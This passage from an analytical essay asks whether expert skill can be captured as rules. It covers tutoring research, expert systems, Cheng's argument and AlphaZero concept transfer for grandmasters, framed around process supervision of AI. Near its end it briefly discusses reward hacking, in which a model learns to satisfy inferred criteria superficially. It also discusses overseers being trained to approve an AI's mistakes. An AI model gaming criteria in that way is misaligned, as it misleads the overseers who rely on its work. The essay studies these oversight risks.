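The inferred rules were roughly as accurate as the specialists. For breast cancer, the best version was also the shortest, with 7 conditions instead of 160. But both the rules and the specialists were right less often than someone who always predicted that the cancer would not return. That prediction would have been right 70% of the time, based on the public copy of these records, which lists 201 patients whose cancer did not return and 85 whose cancer did.

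These trials are also weaker evidence about unstated expertise than the soybean experiment. The breast cancer rules came from patients' outcomes five years after surgery, not from doctors' decisions, so they could match the specialists without containing anything the specialists knew. And because no specialist wrote a competing set of rules, the trials can't show whether stated rules would have done worse.

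### Steps inferred from tutors' replies

Language models can infer a standard from ordinary text, without anyone first choosing 41 descriptors. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used real conversations in which a child in first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert tutor would have given instead. In one, a child says that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike eats.

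Earlier researchers interviewed four expert tutors and used cognitive task analysis to produce a three-step method: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a list of options, such as "careless" for the error or "provide a hint" for the strategy.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it what decisions expert teachers make before replying. It produced steps such as acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, they also had it write steps without seeing any conversations, and write exactly three steps after seeing the conversations.

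In one study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. In the other, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for sounding human. The table shows how much each kind of guidance improved GPT-4o's replies, and how far the novices' replies fell short of the experts'.

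| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap behind experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Expert tutors' three-step method | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, no limit | 0.716 | −0.088 |

With the unlimited steps that GPT-4o inferred from conversations, its replies scored 0.246 points higher than with the experts' method. Novices benefited more from these steps. Their gap with the experts was 0.517 points smaller than with the experts' method, and it was also significantly smaller than with any other guidance. The estimated gap of −0.088 puts these novices slightly ahead of the experts, but it is too uncertain to establish that the two groups were equally good. GPT-4o's other two sets of steps did no better for novices than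 the experts' method.

The inferred steps' advantage over the experts' method was mostly in how caring the replies were. The two kinds of guidance did not differ statistically significantly in usefulness in either study. The inferred steps tell the tutor to acknowledge the student's effort near the start and to finish with encouragement, whereas the experts' method lists encouragement as one of many options. Around 60% of the replies from novices who had read the inferred steps began with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try".

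This is poor evidence that the experts had knowledge they could not put into words. Any of the four tutors could presumably have said "start with some praise" if asked to advise a beginner. They had instead helped build a scheme for classifying decisions, which is awkward to follow while writing to a child. Cho and colleagues also tried two sets of general tutoring tips from university websites, and GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with these as with the inferred steps. So people had already written down guidance that worked well, although replies based on the inferred steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness.

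### How far to trust the scores

In the main analysis, GPT-4o inferred the steps, wrote the replies and scored them, so it may have favoured its own style. It scored expert tutors' replies only about 0.04 points above its own unguided replies, and 0.675 points below the replies it wrote using the inferred steps. GPT-4o may really write better replies than expert tutors do, but the inferred steps were supposed to describe how those experts respond. For replies that followed the steps to score so much higher than the experts' own, the steps must have added something, or the scoring must have rewarded something that the experts did not think worth including.

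The main findings held when xAI's Grok scored the replies, and when two newer Claude models each carried out the whole procedure. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' method did better than any of the inferred steps.

The researchers had also added a sentence to the definition of a useful reply, favouring replies that help students find their own mistakes over replies that give the answer. This is sensible for teaching, and it probably counted against GPT-4o's unguided replies, one of which worked through a child's whole calculation. But it is unlikely to explain the advantage over the experts' method, which came mainly from how caring the replies were.

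As a partial check, eight human tutors rated 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. Their rankings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's, at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. But the tutors used the same definitions as GPT-4o, so the check shows that GPT-4o applied the definitions much as tutors would, not that the definitions capture good tutoring. Forty replies are also too few to confirm a difference of a quarter of a point. No child read any of the replies, so nobody knows which guidance would have taught children the most.

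### Letting experts inspect an inferred standard

A developer could use this approach for process supervision. An expert would mark the steps of some reasoning traces without giving reasons, and a language model would infer criteria that fit the marks. The expert would then object to any criteria that seemed wrong.

Reading the criteria can reveal faults that a score doesn't show. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the decisions tutors make before their first reply. The list included asking the student to explain the idea back and ending the interaction with encouragement for the student's progress, which a tutor would do later in the conversation. An experienced tutor would probably notice this immediately, even though the list improved novices' scores.

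However, an expert's approval of the criteria is weak evidence that the expert uses them. Bloomfield's *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* made this objection in the 1980s about Expert-Ease, a commercial program that inferred rules from examples. An inferred rule, like PUFF's rules for lung tests, may match an expert's decisions even if the expert didn't use it to make them. Experts who help build such a system also tend to adopt its assumptions, and may tell the engineers what they want to hear.

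Bloomfield gave the program ten points on a graph and told it which ones lay on the line $X = Y$. The program divided the graph into rectangular regions and labelled each "yes" or "no", without discovering that the two numbers had to be equal. The regions classified all ten points correctly, but a new point could easily fall in the wrong one. The inferred rule for purple seed stain may have the same weakness. It works if the 17 diseases are the only possibilities, but it could misdiagnose a new disease that also left the leaves normal and damaged the seeds without changing their size. A rule that mentioned the purple colour would be less likely to fail.

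The difference matters in training because of reward hacking. If careful reasoners usually mention a study's sample size, a model might infer "mentions the sample size" as a criterion, and training on that criterion could teach a system to mention sample sizes everywhere without reasoning more carefully. The developer would therefore need to keep collecting new marks from the experts, especially on steps that score highly on the criteria.

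Bloomfield also pointed out that inferring rules moves the knowledge acquisition bottleneck instead of removing it. Someone still has to choose examples that cover the subject, and experts who can't explain their skill may not know which examples would convey it. Language models reduce the related problem of choosing descriptors because they can read a whole conversation or trace, but they can't learn from anything the expert noticed that isn't in the text.

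### The case that some skill cannot be stated

All of this assumes that rules can express at least a useful part of what experts know. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the most valuable part is impossible to put into rules, for people and for language models alike. The argument about models runs as follows:

1. Suppose a set of rules that people can read fully described what a language model does.
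2. Such a set of rules would amount to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules can exist, and the abilities that make language models better than expert systems must be the ones that rules cannot capture.

Cheng illustrates human skill with the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose knife moves effortlessly through an ox. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, the force of the cut, the wear on the blade and much else, all of which affect one another. Cheng thinks if-then rules cannot capture such a skill, however many someone writes, because rules are separate statements, while these quantities vary continuously and depend on one another. Cheng therefore rejects the explanation given by Collins and others, that there is too much to work out or write down.

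The argument about models fails at its third step. The expert systems people have built are weaker than language models, but this is little evidence about every set of rules anyone could write. A set of rules that fully described a language model would, by definition, be just as capable. It might be far too long for anyone to understand, but then the obstacle would be length, and Cheng rejects that explanation.

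The argument about Cook Ding has more merit, because if-then rules do badly at handling relationships in which the right value of one variable depends on another. Bloomfield's program needed a patchwork of regions to approximate a line that the equation $X = Y$ describes exactly. In De Langhe's experiment with mobile phones, the effect of each feature also depended on the others, yet a short formula described the relationship. So a skill that is hard to express in if-then rules can be easy to express in another form.

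Even if someone found a formula for how Cook Ding uses his knife, it would probably be useless to an apprentice butchering an ox. That matters for training people, but a supervisor of AI needs less, because even a partial standard can help. For example, PLANT/ds included the right disease among its suggestions 96.9% of the time using only what pathologists had said. Experts can also mark work without stating any rules. Cheng describes apprentices learning in much this way, by practising while a master tells them whether they are right or wrong.

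### Teaching grandmasters without a description

Experts can also learn from a machine through examples. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games and plays better than any person.

The researchers represented a concept as a list of numbers, $v$, that picks out a pattern in the program's internal activity. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. To find a concept, the researchers compared the chosen continuation with a worse one and looked for the simplest $v$ that was at least as strongly present in the chosen one at every move:

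$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

$z_t^{+}$ is the program's internal activity at move $t$ of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the same for the worse continuation. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. For concepts that AlphaZero avoided, the researchers reversed the inequality.

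To find which patterns were worth teaching, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a pattern, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the patterns. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those patterns did not seem specific to AlphaZero's games as opposed to those of human grandmasters.

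Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to find the best move in puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles shared one.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
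| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

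Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind this puzzle, roughly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals. That could describe much good chess, and they acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the concept's examples have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The study was small and had no control group, so it can't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they point out that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped settle the question.

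If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, an expert's judgement of good steps can change. Farquhar and colleagues accepted that an overseer would reject a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 because the overseer could not see its merit. An overseer who had studied enough such moves might approve some of them without being able to say why. This training would be safe to try in chess, where game results had already shown that AlphaZero's judgement was better than the grandmasters'. Where nobody has established that the system's judgement is better, the same training could teach an overseer to approve the system's mistakes.
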